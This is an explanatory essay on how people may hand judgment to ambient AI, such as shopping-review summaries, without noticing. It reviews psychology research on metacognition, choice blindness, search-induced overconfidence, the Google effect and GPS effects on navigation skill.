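# Detecting and Measuring Unnoticed Cognitive Offloading to Ambient AI

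## What is unnoticed cognitive offloading, and what makes an AI system ambient?

Cognitive offloading is using something outside the head to reduce the mental work a task requires. People do it when they write a shopping list or set an alarm, and they usually know they are doing it. In unnoticed cognitive offloading, people don't know, or don't fully know, that they are offloading, and they exercise less judgment than they believe. Researchers in psychology and human–computer interaction have begun to study this possibility because AI is now built into search pages, shopping sites, documents and office software, where it offers summaries and suggestions that nobody asked for.

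Amazon's review summaries are a simple example. In the summer of 2023, the company began testing a short AI-written paragraph that opens with "Customers say", condenses a product's reviews, and appears above them. Suppose a shopper looking for a camera reads in the summary that buyers find the autofocus slow, scrolls through three or four reviews, and moves on to another model. If a friend asks why, the shopper says it was because of the reviews. That may be true, but the shopper may also have decided after reading the summary and read the reviews only as confirmation. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, ran an experiment with these summaries and found that participants often underestimated the summaries' influence on them, a pattern the researchers call "unrecognized reliance".

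### Offloading and the terms around it

Offloading is usually defined as a physical action that changes what a task requires a person to process, so that the task is less mentally demanding. This definition comes from *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016), which gives the examples of tilting the head to look at a rotated picture and setting a reminder on a phone.

The words "physical action" fit poorly with AI that nobody asked for, since the shopper only read down the page. The broader wording, "something outside the head", avoids this problem, but for offloading to occur, some mental work must still go undone. A summary may well sway a shopper who weighs every review as carefully as ever, but that shopper has offloaded nothing. In the Amazon experiment, Wang and colleagues showed every participant both the summary and the reviews and measured how ratings changed. This is good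 evidence of unrecognised influence, but only indirect evidence that anyone did less judging.

Offloading is often confused with related terms. *Behavioural reliance* is how far a person's decisions actually follow or depend on AI output, and *perceived reliance* is how far the person believes they did. Neither is the same as giving up judgment. For example, a doctor who rereads a scan from scratch and then accepts the AI's finding has followed the AI but still used their own judgment.

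*Overreliance* is accepting AI output that is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines it this way and pairs it with under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice. Because the definition depends on whether the output was right, it can miss how the person decided to accept it. Someone who checks carefully but still accepts a wrong answer has overrelied, while someone who accepts a correct answer without checking has not. *Automation bias* is giving automated advice more weight than the available evidence warrants, which can lead to overreliance. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law blog's digest of a large international review, uses the term more loosely, for overreliance in general.

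Trust is an attitude rather than a behaviour. A person who trusts a system expects it to help when the outcome is uncertain. *Trust calibration* is how closely a person's trust in a system matches the system's reliability. Raees and Papangelis point out that trust and reliance can differ, because a person may have to use a system they trust little.

*Deskilling* is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. Inside Privacy repeats the review's example of clinicians who found fewer tumours during colonoscopies after several months of working with AI. Offloading happens during a task, while deskilling persists afterwards, so a person could offload all afternoon without noticing and lose no skill. Sam Gilbert, who co-wrote the standard definition, doubts that AI will cause widespread deskilling. *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?* (Pillay, 2026) reports his point that maps removed people's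 incentive to memorise routes but not their capacity to do so.

### Two parts, two measurements

In unnoticed offloading, a person exercises less judgment while believing that they are still exercising it. That belief is part of *metacognition*, the monitoring and regulating of one's own thinking. The usual account of offloading assumes that people control it through metacognition. They compare their own ability with the tool's, decide what to hand over, and adjust when they see the result. Fan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction*, argue that people can also inadvertently hand over the monitoring. Alam (2026), in *PAUSE*, a paper on a self-reflection tool for AI users, adds that people are least able to detect the loss when they offload evaluation itself. That makes sense, since detecting the loss requires evaluation.

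Crossing the two parts gives four combinations.

| | Believes they are judging | Believes they are not judging |
|---|---|---|
| **Is judging** | Ordinary judgment: a shopper weighs the reviews and knows it | Unclaimed judgment: an editor says "I just took the AI's version" but threw out two bad paragraphs |
| **Is not judging** | Unnoticed offloading: a shopper adopts the summary's verdict and credits the reviews | Knowing offloading: a cook sets an oven alarm and stops watching the clock |

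Real cases come in degrees, and most people who use a summary will have done some judging, but the table shows the measurement problem. Tests of behaviour can distinguish its rows but not its columns. One such test is the *planted error*, a known mistake that a researcher puts into AI output to see whether the user catches it. Another is the *withdrawal test*, which measures performance once the AI help is gone. A user who misses a planted error may have believed they were checking, or may have decided not to bother. A questionnaire can identify the people who say they checked, but not which of them did.

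Taking each measurement from a different group doesn't solve this either. Suppose half the users of a tool fail to check its output, and half the users in a separate survey say they check it. Unnoticed offloading could affect half of all users, if the people who say they check are exactly the people who don't, or nobody, if they are exactly the people who do. Since the same two numbers fit both cases, a study has to take both measurements from the same people.

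A study that compares measurements of a person's offloading should also take them on the same task. Meyerhoff, Grinschgl and colleagues (2021), in *Individual differences in cognitive offloading*, tested 65 students twice on each of two memory tasks. How much a student offloaded on one task was fairly stable from day to day, but it did not predict how much they offloaded on the other.

Some experiments record these measures separately. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Lin and colleagues (2026) recorded three separate outcomes: what participants thought of a conversational AI, whether they recognised its influence, and how their decisions changed from before to after. Researchers can also use confidence ratings to calculate *metacognitive sensitivity*, which is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. This is useful, but it doesn't quite measure the belief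 in question, because people can feel sure of an answer without thinking that they worked it out themselves.

How often someone uses AI is a poor measure of how much thinking they offload to it. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) gives the example of two people who each use an AI ten times, one to polish sentences and the other to produce the central argument. The thinking left to each person is very different, even though their usage counts are the same.

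### Offloading a task and surrendering it

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) distinguish offloading from a more extreme handover they call *cognitive surrender*. To psychology's System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate, they add a System 3 for AI reasoning that takes place outside the brain. They describe offloading as a process in which the person's own reasoning stays active. The person starts on the problem, gets help from the AI with part of it, and works the result into an answer. In cognitive surrender, the person looks at the problem briefly and adopts the AI's answer as their own without checking it. Shaw and Nave also describe an "autopilot" route, where the person never engages with the problem.

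The line between offloading and surrender is hard to draw in practice. The paper gives using GPS to navigate as an example of offloading, but it also includes following Google Maps through unfamiliar streets among the everyday habits it uses to introduce surrender. Both descriptions probably fit, for different drivers. The distinction depends on how much a driver keeps thinking about the route, which can vary between drivers using the same tool.

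*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) puts more weight on the tool. It argues that calculators and search engines left the reasoning with the student, whereas generative AI lets the student give up the reasoning itself, and it treats a decline in study time and retention on maths problems as surrender on a large scale. That may be right, but a student who pastes homework into a chatbot to get it over with knows who did the work, so this kind of surrender isn't unnoticed. Shaw and Nave suggest that people may not know when or why they have deferred, but their definition of surrender doesn't require this ignorance. Unnoticed offloading can also happen without surrender, as when someone reads half the evidence, weighs it a little, and honestly believes they weighed it all.

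Handing work over can be useful. A calendar entry, for example, makes you more likely to keep a doctor's appointment. Fan and colleagues accept that giving AI a trivial one-off task can be a good use of limited attention, and Shaw and Nave say that deferring to a statistically better system may be the best choice in areas such as risk assessment. In education, whether offloading is useful depends on the purpose of the task. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) says that a student who asks an assistant how to approach a problem still gets the practice, but one who asks for the full solution loses most of it.

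Sensible deference to an AI hides lost judgment, because when the output is correct, a person who checked it and a person who accepted it unchecked give the same answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, designed their experiments around this difficulty. They asked about tiny visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, because the model they used got almost all of them wrong, which ruled out efficient delegation as an explanation for participants' deference. For a related reason, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes cases where a person's first answer already matches the AI's, since reliance can't be distinguished from independent agreement in those cases.

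The same ambiguity affects *human oversight*, any arrangement in which a person is responsible for checking, correcting or stopping an AI system. A reviewer who approves a hundred correct outputs leaves the same record whether or not they read them. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) warns that AI assistance can make oversight look stronger than it is.

### What makes AI ambient

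*Ambient AI* is AI that acts inside another product or setting without anyone asking it each time. Search summaries, text suggestions and automatic note-taking are examples. Some people use the word more narrowly. Envisioning's glossary entry *Ambient Agent* (2024) reserves "ambient agent" for software that runs continuously in the background, follows a stream such as meeting audio or document edits, and determines when to act. The Amazon summary doesn't meet this narrower definition, but it is ambient in the broader sense because the shopper didn't ask for it.

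Without a request, there is no moment at which a person decides to hand something over. Ambient AI also sits in places where people are already doing something else. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) describes assistants inside platforms where users are busy reading and responding to content, so the AI becomes part of the page rather than a separate tool to consult. Ambient AI is also continuous, with another summary on the next product and another suggestion for the next sentence.

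Ambient AI output often arrives before the user has formed a view, and this may be its most important feature. Wang and colleagues found that summaries had more influence when they appeared before the reviews. They also cite 2025 Pew Research Center work in which people who saw an AI summary in their search results were less likely to click on the links. Those people may never see the material that could have changed their minds.

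Not every product has all of these features, though text suggestions come close. Automatic meeting notes run continuously, but they reach people after the meeting, when most already have opinions about what happened.

Using a chatbot is different because you have to open it, put your problem into words, and read a reply to the question you asked. Each step gives you a chance to think, and you are likely to remember having asked. Shaw told Pillay that "I always try to think first and then prompt." That rule is reasonable for a chatbot, but it doesn't help with a summary that is already on the screen. Ambient AI isn't necessarily worse, though, because people who ask for an answer presumably want one and may be more willing to adopt it than people who skim past a paragraph they never requested.

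Most experiments on AI and judgment use chatbots, or give people a single recommendation to accept or reject, so their findings apply to ambient AI only by inference. Shaw and Nave gave their participants an optional chatbot. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a multi-step procedure, in which participants typically answer alone, see the advice, and answer again. The first answer is the baseline for measuring reliance. Ambient AI tends to remove this baseline, because its output has already helped form the user's opinion by the time anyone asks for it.

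Marcoccia and colleagues provide the most direct link between requested and ambient AI advice. In one of their experiments participants could request advice, and in the next it appeared automatically. Where no money was at stake, people without AI declined to answer about 32% of the time in the first experiment and 35% in the second. With AI, those rates fell to 2% and 1%. Because these were separate experiments, they don't cleanly test requested against unrequested advice, but the effects were about the same size. Six quiz questions with advice attached also can't reproduce the habit someone forms by scrolling past a summary every day for a year.

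*How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) compared help on request with help that a timer triggered when the user had been idle. Performance and overall use of the AI were similar, and participants in the timer group reported no loss of agency. They controlled the timer through their own settings, so this is a mild form of ambient AI at best. Their reports about agency are also hard to interpret, because people who had lost some without noticing would also have reported no loss.

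## Why might people fail to notice that a tool is doing their thinking?

In most experiments on offloading, people notice that they are doing it, and their choices largely fit the usual account, in which metacognition controls what they offload. Explaining unnoticed offloading requires identifying how this process could fail.

### Offloading as a choice

In *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, Hu, Luo and Fleming (2019) gave 27 people lists of 40 word pairs to learn. Half the pairs were easy, because the two words were related, and half were hard. After seeing each pair, participants could save it to the computer, up to 20 pairs per list. They saved 75% of the hard pairs and 15% of the easy ones.

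In the test that followed, a right answer won 20 points and a wrong answer lost 20. On half of the trials, participants could give up 3 points for a hint, which showed them the first two letters of the missing word if they had saved that pair. Since a right answer scored 40 points more than a wrong one, a hint raised the expected score only if it increased the chance of recall by more than 3/40, or 7.5 percentage points. Participants presumably didn't calculate this, but in the model that best fitted their choices, they expected a hint to help more when their own memory of the pair was weaker. In follow-up experiments, Hu and colleagues also asked for confidence ratings, which predicted when people used the saved information.

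People's confidence in their memory guides how much they offload, even when that confidence is mistaken. In *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading*, Boldt and Gilbert (2019) had 363 people drag ten numbered circles, in order, to the bottom of a box, except for three that they had to remember to drag to other sides. Participants could remind themselves by moving those three close to the correct sides in advance. The researchers told about half of them about this trick and left the rest to think of it. On a measure of how often people set these reminders, the group that was told scored 53% and the other group scored 39%. In both groups, people who were less confident in their memory set more reminders, even after the researchers controlled for how well participants had actually remembered.

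So people can monitor themselves and still choose badly. Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, measured how badly, using a similar circle task. On each trial, participants could earn 10 points per correct circle from memory, or a smaller number of points with reminders. The break-even value is

10 × (accuracy from memory) ÷ (accuracy with reminders).

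If a correct answer from memory earns 10 points, someone who gets 60% right from memory and 100% right with reminders should use reminders only when a correct answer with them earns more than 6 points. In the first experiment, with 164 people, the untrained group broke even at 6.7 points on average but switched to reminders at 5.1, so they gave up points for help they didn't need. The other group first did five practice trials in which they predicted their score and then saw their real one, and their gap was 0.8 points, half that of the untrained group.

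A second experiment, with 416 people, did not reproduce this fall in average overuse. In both experiments, though, the size of people's errors fell, regardless of direction. In the second, trained participants mispredicted their own memory by 19 percentage points rather than 25, and switched 2.0 points away from break-even rather than 2.4. These gains are modest, and Ngai and Gilbert had not preregistered the analyses that ignore direction. An earlier, nine-trial version of the training had improved people's predictions without changing their use of reminders. I would put more weight on the finding that making predictions did not reliably help unless people also saw how they had done.

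### When nobody asks

Ambient AI may give people no occasion for this monitoring. This is a hypothesis drawn from experiments on other things.

In the circle task, the program pauses so that participants can choose between using memory and reminders. Making that choice gives them a reason to consider how good their memory is. Participants who choose reminders know they did so, and in training they also see how well they do without them.

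The shopper reading Amazon's review summary gets no such question, so they have no particular reason to wonder how well they would judge the camera themselves. They see the summary before forming an opinion they could compare it with. They also have no request to remember later, because they never asked for the summary. They never learn what they would have concluded alone, so they lack the feedback that Ngai and Gilbert's participants needed. When the friend asks about the decision, the shopper has to reconstruct the answer, and crediting the reviews is a reasonable guess.

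Some of these steps are less certain than others. People can consider how confident they are without being prompted, as Boldt and Gilbert's uninstructed participants did when they came up with the reminders themselves. But those participants had to do something to offload, whereas the shopper only has to keep reading. Habit may also have the same effect with tools people open deliberately, in which case the missing request would matter less than the hypothesis implies.

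### How well people know their own reasons

People may fail to notice that a tool is doing their thinking because they are poor at reporting why they did something. The classic case for this is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, yet 40% chose the one on the far right and only 12% chose the far left. They explained their choices by the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned the position, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had played any part.

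Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour by working out what would plausibly make someone act that way, rather than by observing the cause. As evidence, they cited cases where outsiders who had only heard the situation described gave much the same explanations as the people who had been in it.

People can report some parts of their thinking more accurately than others. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that people can report fairly accurately what they are attending to if they talk while doing a task. They are less accurate when asked afterwards why they did it. Answering "Did the AI influence your decision?" requires this second kind of report.

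*Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) found that people will explain choices they never made. The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants spotted the swap at the time on only 13% of these trials. Including swaps they said afterwards that they had noticed, the figure was about a quarter. On the other trials, participants explained the choice as if it were their own, and some praised details, such as earrings, that only the face they had rejected had. The researchers named this *choice blindness*, and others have since tried similar swaps with AI-written text.

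The detection rate might be much higher for a decision people cared about, since choosing between two strangers' faces matters little and few people expect a scientist to use sleight of hand on them. Still, participants gave apparently sincere explanations of judgments they had not made. A shopper's sincere account of weighing the reviews is therefore weak evidence that they actually weighed them.

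People can also misremember how confident they were. At the end of their second experiment, Ngai and Gilbert asked participants to recall the confidence ratings they had given at the start. The recalled ratings had shifted towards participants' actual performance by an average of 5 to 9 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the group, and the training did not affect this shift. If people misremember their confidence within a single session, it is risky to ask them at the end of a week whether they doubted an AI's suggestion.

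People's reports of how much they offload can also differ from what they actually do. Grinschgl, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2020), in *From metacognitive beliefs to strategy selection*, gave 159 students three memory tests. Regardless of the students' real scores, the researchers told one group that they were below average and another that they were above average. A third group got no feedback. All of the students then copied a coloured pattern, which they could do by memorising it or by repeatedly looking back at the original. Students who had been told their memory was poor said they had relied more on looking back than those who had been told it was good, but the researchers found no such difference in what the groups actually did. This suggests that people answer questions about their offloading partly based on how they see themselves. However, the study could have missed a small effect,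 and it doesn't show unnoticed offloading, since the students' reports differed but their behaviour apparently did not.

### Borrowed knowledge and the feeling of ease

In several experiments, people overestimated their own knowledge after using a search engine, even though it was obvious that they had used one.

Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), in *Searching for Explanations*, had some participants look up answers to questions such as how a zip works, while others answered without the internet. Both groups then rated how well they could explain things in unrelated subjects, and the searchers rated themselves higher. Flanagin and Lew (2022), who ran three further studies of this effect, give the example of people who searched for information about the phases of the moon and then believed they knew more about American history. Ordinary learning can't explain the difference, because information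 about the moon doesn't add to anyone's knowledge of American history.

*People Mistake the Internet's Knowledge for Their Own* (Ward, 2021) reports that, across eight experiments, people who had used Google to answer general knowledge questions were more confident in their own memory and thinking. They also predicted that they would know more on a later test without the internet, which answers the possible objection that people now take "can you explain this?" to mean "could you, with a phone?"

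The effect held up in a fairly strict replication. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) compared people who searched for explanations with people who read the same explanations without searching. Across four experiments, the searchers rated their own ability to explain more highly. Eliseev and Marsh link this to previewing search results, which can make an explanation feel familiar before the searcher has properly read it.

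That false familiarity is an example of a more general error. Psychologists use *fluency* to mean how easily a person recalls or takes in information. Fluency is normally a decent sign of knowledge, because people find it easier to answer questions about things they know well. But a search engine makes the answer come easily whether or not the person knew it, so fluency stops being a reliable sign. Hamilton and Qi, in *Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding*, tested this in a question-answering experiment and found that people became more confident in their internal knowledge when answers were easier to retrieve from the internet. They had in mind features such as the panels and snippets that put an answer at the top of the results page. AI summaries also provide ready answers, in smoother prose, so they probably have the same effect, although the experiment doesn't settle that.

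Ward's research also comes closest to testing the missing-question hypothesis. In one experiment, described in PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory*, participants who had to write down an answer before consulting Google were less confident in their own abilities than people who simply googled, and they predicted lower scores on a future test. Ward got a similar result by delaying the search results, which gave people time to search their memories first. Trying to answer from memory first seems to help people notice what they don't know.

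All of these participants knew that they had searched, but they misjudged how much of the knowledge was their own. That mistake is closely related to unnoticed offloading but isn't an example of it. The difference between the two may be shrinking, though. Fisher points out that Google often completes the query and displays the answer in a box, without a click.

### The "Google effect"

*Google Effects on Memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011) is the most famous study of search engines and memory, but it adds less than its fame suggests. In the first of its four experiments, people answered trivia questions and then named the colour in which various words appeared. After hard questions, they were slower to name the colour of computer-related words, possibly because the questions had made them think of the internet. The other three experiments tested memory, and found that people remembered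 less of what they expected to be able to look up later and were better at remembering where to find it.

Two attempts to replicate the colour-naming result have failed. Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 experiments, including this one, and did not find the colour-naming effect. Sparrow objected to details of their design, such as showing people the same words more than once. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, repeated the experiment with changes to meet these objections. After hard questions, the 89 participants in the analysis averaged 821 milliseconds for internet words and 825 for other words. The data were about five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

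Neither team repeated the memory experiments, so it is an overstatement to say that the Google effect "failed to replicate". Gong and Yang (2024) offer a meta-analysis, *Google effects on memory*, in support of the effect, but it is hard to interpret. It pooled 35 comparisons from 22 published articles, on subjects ranging from mental load to self-confidence to brain activity, and left out unpublished work. The effects ran from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations. We can learn little about any one of these subjects from an average across all of them.

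The memory result does reappear in the laboratory, where people remember less of what a computer has saved if practice has shown them that saving works. The difference disappears if they have learned that it doesn't. This looks more like people sensibly declining to memorise what they can rely on finding again than like their memory getting worse.

### Is it a problem if the tool works?

It may be harmless that people don't notice their reliance on tools if those tools are mostly trustworthy. Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further in *The Extended Mind* (1998), arguing that a tool can be part of its user's mind. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while Inga, who has a healthy memory, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory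 does for Inga, because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, and automatically believes what he reads there.

On this view, it doesn't matter whether people notice that they are relying on a tool. Inga doesn't notice herself consulting her memory, and nobody faults her for it. The view poses a further problem for anyone worried about unnoticed offloading, because Otto's unquestioning acceptance of what he reads in his notebook is one of the reasons it counts as part of his mind.

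A more practical version of the argument assumes only that effort is limited. Suppose a review summary misleads a shopper once in a hundred times, and each mistake costs $20. Even a perfect check would then save the shopper only 20 cents on average, which is less than the time needed to read thirty reviews is worth. The shopper can spend that effort on something else. In experiments, people learned a new file better when they had first saved the previous one.

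Both arguments are right about a good deal of everyday life, and I don't think a shopper who buys a slightly worse camera has much to regret. But Clark and Chalmers also mentioned a condition they were less sure about, which is that the person consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past. Otto met it because he wrote the entries himself. A shopper has never seen the summary before, let alone written or vetted it. Without this condition, a lot of ambient AI might count as part of the user's mind, but its output could still be wrong, just as Inga's own memories can be.

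The calculation about the 20 cents requires someone to know the tool's error rate, which people learn partly by finding its mistakes. Someone who knowingly skips the check knows that they have learned nothing about the tool, but someone who wrongly believes they have been checking can take a hundred summaries with no mistakes found as proof of reliability, even though they would have found none either way. Unnoticed offloading is worse than the knowing kind in this sense, because it distorts the evidence people need to decide whether to offload.

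Relying on a tool does clear harm when the tool fails. When experimenters secretly alter information that people have stored externally, people often miss the change and absorb the false information into their own memory. The same could happen to Otto, the man in "The Extended Mind" who uses a notebook as his memory, if somebody altered his notes.

An accurate tool can also be unavailable when someone needs it. Using the internet made Ward's participants expect to do better on a test they would take without it. A student who makes the same mistake stops revising too early and doesn't realize it until the exam.

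Sometimes a person is involved only to check a tool's work. If a hospital has a pharmacist review the doses that a program recommends, and the pharmacist approves them without really looking, the records will show two opinions although the patient got only one. This is true even if every dose is right.

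## What has GPS done to navigation skill, and did drivers notice?

Drivers who follow GPS directions know that the device is finding the way for them, but they might not notice a slow loss of their own ability to navigate. GPS is a useful case because people have relied on it long enough for such a loss to build up, and researchers have measured both how well people navigate and how well they think they do.

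### Two ways to learn a route

*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) describes two strategies for navigating without GPS. In the *spatial memory strategy*, a person learns where landmarks are in relation to one another and builds a mental map. This depends on the hippocampus, a part of the brain that also handles memories of events. In the *stimulus-response strategy*, a person learns a series of movements tied to particular places, such as turning left at the bank and right at the school. This depends on the caudate nucleus, which also supports habits such as riding a bicycle.

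Either strategy will get you to work, but if roadworks close the street by the bank, someone with a mental map can find another way, while someone who has learned only the turns may be stuck.

Turn-by-turn guidance resembles the stimulus-response strategy. The driver hears a cue, such as an instruction to turn right at the next junction, and can follow it without knowing where anything is. But this may not give much practice even at stimulus-response learning, because the driver reacts to a voice rather than to a landmark such as the bank, and doesn't have to remember what comes next. Dahmani and Bohbot cite a brain-scanning experiment that fits this account. People moving through a filmed simulation had less activity in the hippocampus when they were told which way to turn than when they chose the turns themselves.

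### Learning less about one route

A driver who follows GPS to a new restaurant may learn little about the way there without becoming worse at learning routes when the GPS is off. A taxi passenger also learns little about the streets, but few people would expect the ride to damage their sense of direction.

Several experiments have found that people learn less about a route when GPS guides them along it. In a 2008 study that Dahmani and Bohbot summarise, Ishikawa and colleagues had people walk six routes with GPS, with a paper map, or unaided after an experimenter had shown them the way. At the end of each route, participants pointed back towards the start and drew the route's shape. The GPS group did worse at both tasks than those the experimenter had shown the way.

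Other experiments have had mixed results. *GPS use and navigation ability*, a review and meta-analysis by Miola, Muffato and colleagues, found six that compared what GPS users and other people learned about an environment. GPS users did worse in two, better in two, and about the same in two. The two results that favour GPS are fairly weak. In one experiment, participants could still use the GPS during the test. In the other, GPS users drew more paths on their maps but remembered no more landmarks.

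Experiments on general ability have to last much longer, and they are rare. Fajnerová, Greguš and colleagues (2018), in *Could Prolonged Usage of GPS Navigation Implemented in Augmented Reality Smart Glasses*, studied 33 people, 17 of whom used smart glasses with GPS for three months. According to Miola and colleagues, these 17 wore the glasses for about three hours a week, and the study found no significant effect on their wayfinding. With groups this small, the study could reliably detect only a very large effect, about one standard deviation.

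Across 18 studies, the meta-analysis also found that GPS use had an average correlation of −0.18 with knowledge of an environment and −0.25 with people's own ratings of their sense of direction. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. The first average combines experiments on a single environment with surveys of everyday GPS use, so it can't distinguish poor learning of one route from a general loss of navigation skill. The average correlation with wayfinding was 0.07, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.41, but most of those experiments tested people while the GPS was on.

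### Fifty drivers in two mazes

Dahmani and Bohbot set out to measure general navigation ability in 50 young adults who drove in Montreal at least four days a week. They interviewed the participants in detail to estimate each person's lifetime hours of GPS use, then had them explore two virtual mazes without GPS.

In one maze, 12 paths led out from a central platform, with landmarks such as mountains and pyramids in the distance. Participants saw the paths in neighbouring pairs and had to learn which path in each pair led to an object. They could learn its position relative to the pyramids, or learn to go left whenever they saw the pyramids. In two probe trials of four choices each, the researchers then changed the pairs, so that a path that had been on the left might now be on the right. People who had learned positions could still find the objects, but those who had learned to go left would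 make mistakes.

In the other maze, participants collected objects from four of eight paths while barriers blocked the rest. The researchers then removed the barriers, and participants had to collect the remaining objects without returning to the paths they had already visited. Afterwards, participants drew a map and explained how they had solved the maze, and the researchers counted the landmarks each participant had noticed and used.

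People with more lifetime hours of GPS use did slightly worse on several measures. The correlation was −0.22 for the first probe trial and for map drawing, −0.20 for use of the spatial memory strategy, and −0.26 for the number of landmarks noticed. Even the largest of these would mean GPS hours accounted for only about 7% of the differences between people. Dahmani and Bohbot used one-sided intervals, on the grounds that they had predicted the direction. In a conventional two-sided test with 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, and none of the correlations with lifetime hours did.

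About three years later, the researchers invited everyone back for an unplanned follow-up, and 13 people came. The correlations were now much larger. After adjusting for earlier scores and GPS experience, people who had used GPS for more hours since the first session did worse on the second probe trial (r = −0.68) and drew worse maps (r = −0.52).

The −0.68 correlation is based on four choices in a maze, made in the second probe trial. The correlation was 0.05 for the first trial and −0.15 for the two combined, with an interval from −0.72 to 0.50. Dahmani and Bohbot use the combined score to classify people's strategies. They say that the second trial also measures how flexibly people learn from their mistakes on the first, so the −0.68 may partly reflect something other than spatial memory. A correlation between changes also doesn't show that anyone got worse. It would be the same if all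 13 people had improved and the heaviest GPS users had improved least.

Testing many correlations also makes it easier to find some by luck. The paper's main table has 55, of which 16 pass its significance threshold. If GPS use were unrelated to all of these measures, we would expect about three to pass, so luck alone does not easily explain 16. But many of the measures overlap and come from the same few people, so lucky results would tend to cluster. Dahmani and Bohbot caution against drawing strong conclusions from the follow-up.

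### Did the drivers notice?

The follow-up also provides the closest evidence in GPS research of an unnoticed decline. In both sessions, participants rated their own sense of direction on a questionnaire with items such as whether they usually remember a new route after travelling it once. Dahmani and Bohbot found no sign that heavier GPS use went with a fall in these ratings, so if the heaviest users did lose skill, they may not have noticed.

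The data can't show whether heavier GPS users felt their sense of direction change more. The correlation between hours of GPS use and change in felt sense of direction was 0.29, with an interval from −0.92 to 0.98, which covers nearly every possible value. Users' confidence could have fallen or risen almost exactly in step with their GPS hours.

Dahmani and Bohbot use the same result to argue that GPS caused the decline. They reason that if people had turned to GPS because their navigation was failing, they would have felt their sense of direction getting worse. This assumes that people can tell when their navigation gets worse, so even a precise version of the result could not support both the conclusion that GPS caused the decline and the conclusion that the decline went unnoticed.

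In this sample, self-rated sense of direction predicted performance poorly. It had no detectable link with scores in the eight-path maze. In the other maze, people who rated themselves more highly learned faster but did worse on the second probe trial (r = −0.28), which Dahmani and Bohbot suggest may reflect false confidence.

Drivers who felt more dependent on GPS also reported a poorer sense of direction, with a correlation of −0.58. Part of this correlation is built into the questions, because one item on the dependence questionnaire is about getting lost easily in new places without GPS. People who report a poor sense of direction also haven't necessarily noticed a decline, since they may always have navigated badly.

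Two later studies also measured both perceived and actual navigation ability. *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 249 people, mostly students, and gave 61 of them an objective test in person. They followed routes around a virtual campus, learned the positions of eight buildings, then pointed from one building to another and placed them all on a blank map. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues, 2025) studied 895 drivers aged 65 or over, who rated their own ability to orient themselves and took online tests of orientation and memory.

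| Study | Measure of GPS use | Link with felt ability | Link with tested ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahmani and Bohbot, first session | Lifetime hours | None detected (0.07) | Slightly worse on some measures (−0.20 to −0.26) |
| Dahmani and Bohbot, first session | Reported reliance | None detected (−0.01) | Worse on the combined probe trials (−0.25) and fewer landmarks noticed (−0.27) |
| Dahmani and Bohbot, first session | Felt dependence | Poorer (−0.58) | Worse on the combined probe trials (−0.25) |
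| Topete and colleagues | Felt dependence | Poorer (−0.56) | Worse (−0.34) |
| Topete and colleagues | Reported turn-by-turn use | Poorer (−0.46) | Not significant (−0.23) |
| Morrissey and colleagues | Reported frequency | Poorer | None detected |

If GPS commonly eroded people's skill without their noticing, heavy users should do worse on tests while rating themselves as highly as everyone else. Two measures in the table, both from Dahmani and Bohbot's study, weakly fit that pattern. One is lifetime hours of GPS use, and the other is reported reliance, which is how often people said they used GPS in various situations. The older drivers showed the opposite pattern, because those who used GPS more frequently rated themselves worse at finding their way, but the tests found no impairment. The difference in self-ratings was small. They were 1.6 points lower for each step up in frequency, on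 a scale with a standard deviation of about 11.

Morrissey and colleagues suggest that how much drivers use GPS depends more on their confidence than on their ability. They also point out that people of this age may have developed their navigation skills before GPS became common, so the result may not apply to people who have had GPS since they learned to drive.

### Which came first?

Poor navigators have an obvious reason to use GPS, so we should expect heavy users to navigate worse on average even if GPS does no harm. This would be *reverse causation*, where the supposed effect is really the cause. Similarly, people who own reading glasses probably read worse without them than people who don't own any, because they already had trouble reading when they bought them.

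Research on offloading gives another reason to expect this. In Boldt and Gilbert's experiment, people set more reminders when they were less confident in their memory. Drivers who are not confident in their navigation may likewise turn to GPS, whatever their actual skill. The same problem affects any study that compares heavy and light users of a tool, including studies of AI use at work.

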